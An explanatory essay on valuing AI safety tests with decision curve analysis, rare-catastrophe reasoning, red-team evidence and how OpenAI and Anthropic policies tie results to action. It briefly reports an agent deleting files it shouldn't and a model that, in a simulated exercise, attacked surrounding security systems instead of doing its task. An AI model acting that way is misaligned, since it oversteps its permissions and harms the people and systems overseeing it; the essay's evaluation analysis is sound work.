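Vickers and Elkin's decision curve analysis, from 2006, asks whether acting on a forecast would do more good than treating everyone or no one. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this from the profit P of treating a sick patient and the loss L of treating a healthy one. Treatment pays when pP exceeds (1 − p)L, so the threshold is

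p_t = L / (L + P)

In the release example, delaying a sound model loses 8 and delaying a flawed one saves 92, so the threshold is 8/100, or 8%. The net benefit of following a test, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines it, is

net benefit = detection rate × prevalence − false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, since people disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed flaw. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 models over a range of thresholds for the release example. One unit is equivalent to catching one flawed model with no false alarms. Releasing every model scores 0.

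| Threshold for delay | Delay every model | Follow test with 10% false alarms | Follow test with 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.6 | 28.1 | 20.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 8% | −32.6 | 21.7 | −11.3 |
| 25% | −266.7 | −1.7 | −128.3 |

At a threshold of 8%, the better test's net benefit is 0.0217 per model. Multiplying this by 92, the loss avoided for each flaw caught, gives 2, the same fall in expected loss as before. Neither test helps at a threshold of 2%, where the developer should delay every model, or at 25%, where it should release every model. The test with 50% false alarms helps only when the threshold is between about 4% and 6%.

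Decision curves can also show which forecast to use when accuracy measures can't. *Decision curve analysis* describes two forecasts of prostate cancer risk, one with a better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) and the other with better calibration. A doctor couldn't choose between them based on either advantage alone.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) points out that decision curve analysis needs only forecasts and outcomes, not outside data on costs. But AI developers have few outcomes. If 5% of models are flawed, a panel of 40 contains about two flawed ones, too few to estimate a detection rate. A developer could estimate the detection rate from experiments with planted flaws and the false-alarm rate from ordinary models, then draw the curve for several assumed prevalences of flawed models.

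### Warnings of rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, even the prevalence of flawed models is a guess. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic flaw is one in 100,000, the loss from releasing a flawed model is 100,000, and the loss from delay is still 8. Release then has an expected loss of 1, and delay is justified only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 8 in 100,000. If a test catches 60% of such flaws and raises false alarms on 1% of sound models, a positive result would raise the chance to about 60 in 100,000, enough to justify delay. Using the test would cut the expected loss from 1 to 0.48, so it is worth running if it costs less than 0.52. No regression could confirm this benefit, because only one model in 100,000 would be flawed.

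A warning can also carry information in cases where a clean result carries almost none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, that it produces harmful output at rate p or at half that rate. After n harmless answers, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a p of 1%, this is 0.07, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. With a p of one in 100,000, it is 0.997, so a clean result provides almost no evidence. A single harmful answer would still double the odds of the higher rate. It would also show that the model can produce such an answer, which no number of clean results can rule out.

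An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more information than a prompt from a fixed set. Kaur calculates that if an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts with a p of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both, its failure would not help tell them apart, however high the success rate.

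A larger possible disaster doesn't always make a test more valuable. This reasoning therefore doesn't justify every test whose proponent can imagine a large enough disaster and claim that the test might give the only warning. If the catastrophe in the example caused a loss of 10 million instead of 100,000, release would have an expected loss of 100, and a clean result would reduce that only to about 40. The developer should delay whatever the test shows, so the test is worthless again.

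The proponent's claim is also partly testable. The flaw is so rare that nearly every ordinary model lacks it, which makes false alarms easy to count. In the original example, a test with a 60% detection rate can change the decision only if its false-alarm rate is below about 7.5%. If the test raised no alarms on 40 independent models, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 7.2%, just low enough. Running the test on models with planted flaws can show whether it detects anything at all. The probability and severity of the catastrophe remain matters of judgement, but rival tests for the same harm can be compared using the same assumptions about both.

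Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if evaluations can measure it, it has a plausible causal path to severe harm, and that harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

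A negative result can cause harm if people treat it as stronger evidence than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. In the release example, a developer who treats a negative result as proof of safety might drop a safeguard that the remaining 2.3% chance of a flaw still justifies.

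More testing can at least show how many surprises probably remain. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If eight kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 runs, the estimate is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version that gives an upper bound on this chance. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing baseline. The bound covers only how often new failures will appear, so a developer would still need to consider how much damage they could do before deciding to stop.

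### Tests that guide repairs

Some tests are valuable because they help engineers choose a repair, even though they don't improve any forecast. Suppose a developer knows that an agent sometimes deletes files it shouldn't. The cause is equally likely to be the training data or the agent's tools, and there is time for only one repair. If the fault remains, the loss is 10. Choosing a repair at random gives an expected loss of 5. A diagnostic test that identifies the cause 80% of the time reduces the expected loss to 2, so the test is worth 3. This is true even if both causes produce the same rate of deletions, in which case the result doesn't help predict how often the unrepaired agent will misbehave.

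*From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments with digital products, recommends giving each evaluation a clear role in decisions. A test of one debugging task may help developers fix a coding agent without determining whether they release it. Other tests serve as guardrails, so a rare but damaging failure can block a launch even if average quality has improved.

A score that forecasts well may be poor for diagnosing problems. After one update to the interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, the agent's overall index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but its rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A recording fault may explain part of the increase. An engineer who saw only the index would still have had no reason to look for a problem. Zhang and Esposito recommend reporting the index's separate parts.

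A test can also check whether a known problem has been fixed. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulated hacking exercise in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence that Astra's training changed this behaviour, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

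A claim that a test guides repairs also needs evidence. A developer could give engineers the diagnostic results for a random half of known faults, then compare how many repairs succeed in each half.

Findings also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether its agent had changed by as much as it did in the largest update. The interval runs from one to 21 weeks. In their simplified model, the best time between evaluations is roughly

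h = √(2c / κq)

where c is the cost of an evaluation, q is how fast the agent's reliability drifts, and κ is the cost of being uncertain about it. If an evaluation becomes four times cheaper, the firm should run it twice as often.

### Which results trigger action

OpenAI's framework links test results to action in stages. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each covered model, with "indicative thresholds", scores it chose in advance as signs of dangerous capability. If no score reaches its threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may recommend no further action. The group can also request "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, or recommend safeguards immediately. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development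 of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

Under these rules, a more precise score matters only near a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, learning that a model scores 40% instead of 20% doesn't change the decision. The cheap tests are useful mainly for deciding when the expensive ones are worth running.

In August 2026, test results on Astra triggered the top level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. It also described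 a two-week pause in some training, but attributed the company's slowdown to both the test results and the Hugging Face incident, so the effect of the tests alone is unclear.

Strict controls were already in place, so follow-up tests could change OpenAI's course mainly by showing that the model didn't need them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the published tasks had leaked into training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws. Astra far outperformed Sol on this set. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model was at the Critical level, and released it on 3 September with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. According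 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties tests to decisions more loosely. It describes dangerous capability levels and the protections each calls for, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached them. Instead, it publishes regular risk reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This avoids tying a decision to a test that may soon be obsolete, as ExploitBench was for Astra. But outsiders can't tell beforehand which result would lead Anthropic to act, and a developer with this much discretion can explain away an unwelcome score.

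*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify, before building a test, which decisions depend on it. Even a developer with a flexible policy could do this by listing, before each test, the results that would change its plans, and revising the list when the test becomes obsolete.
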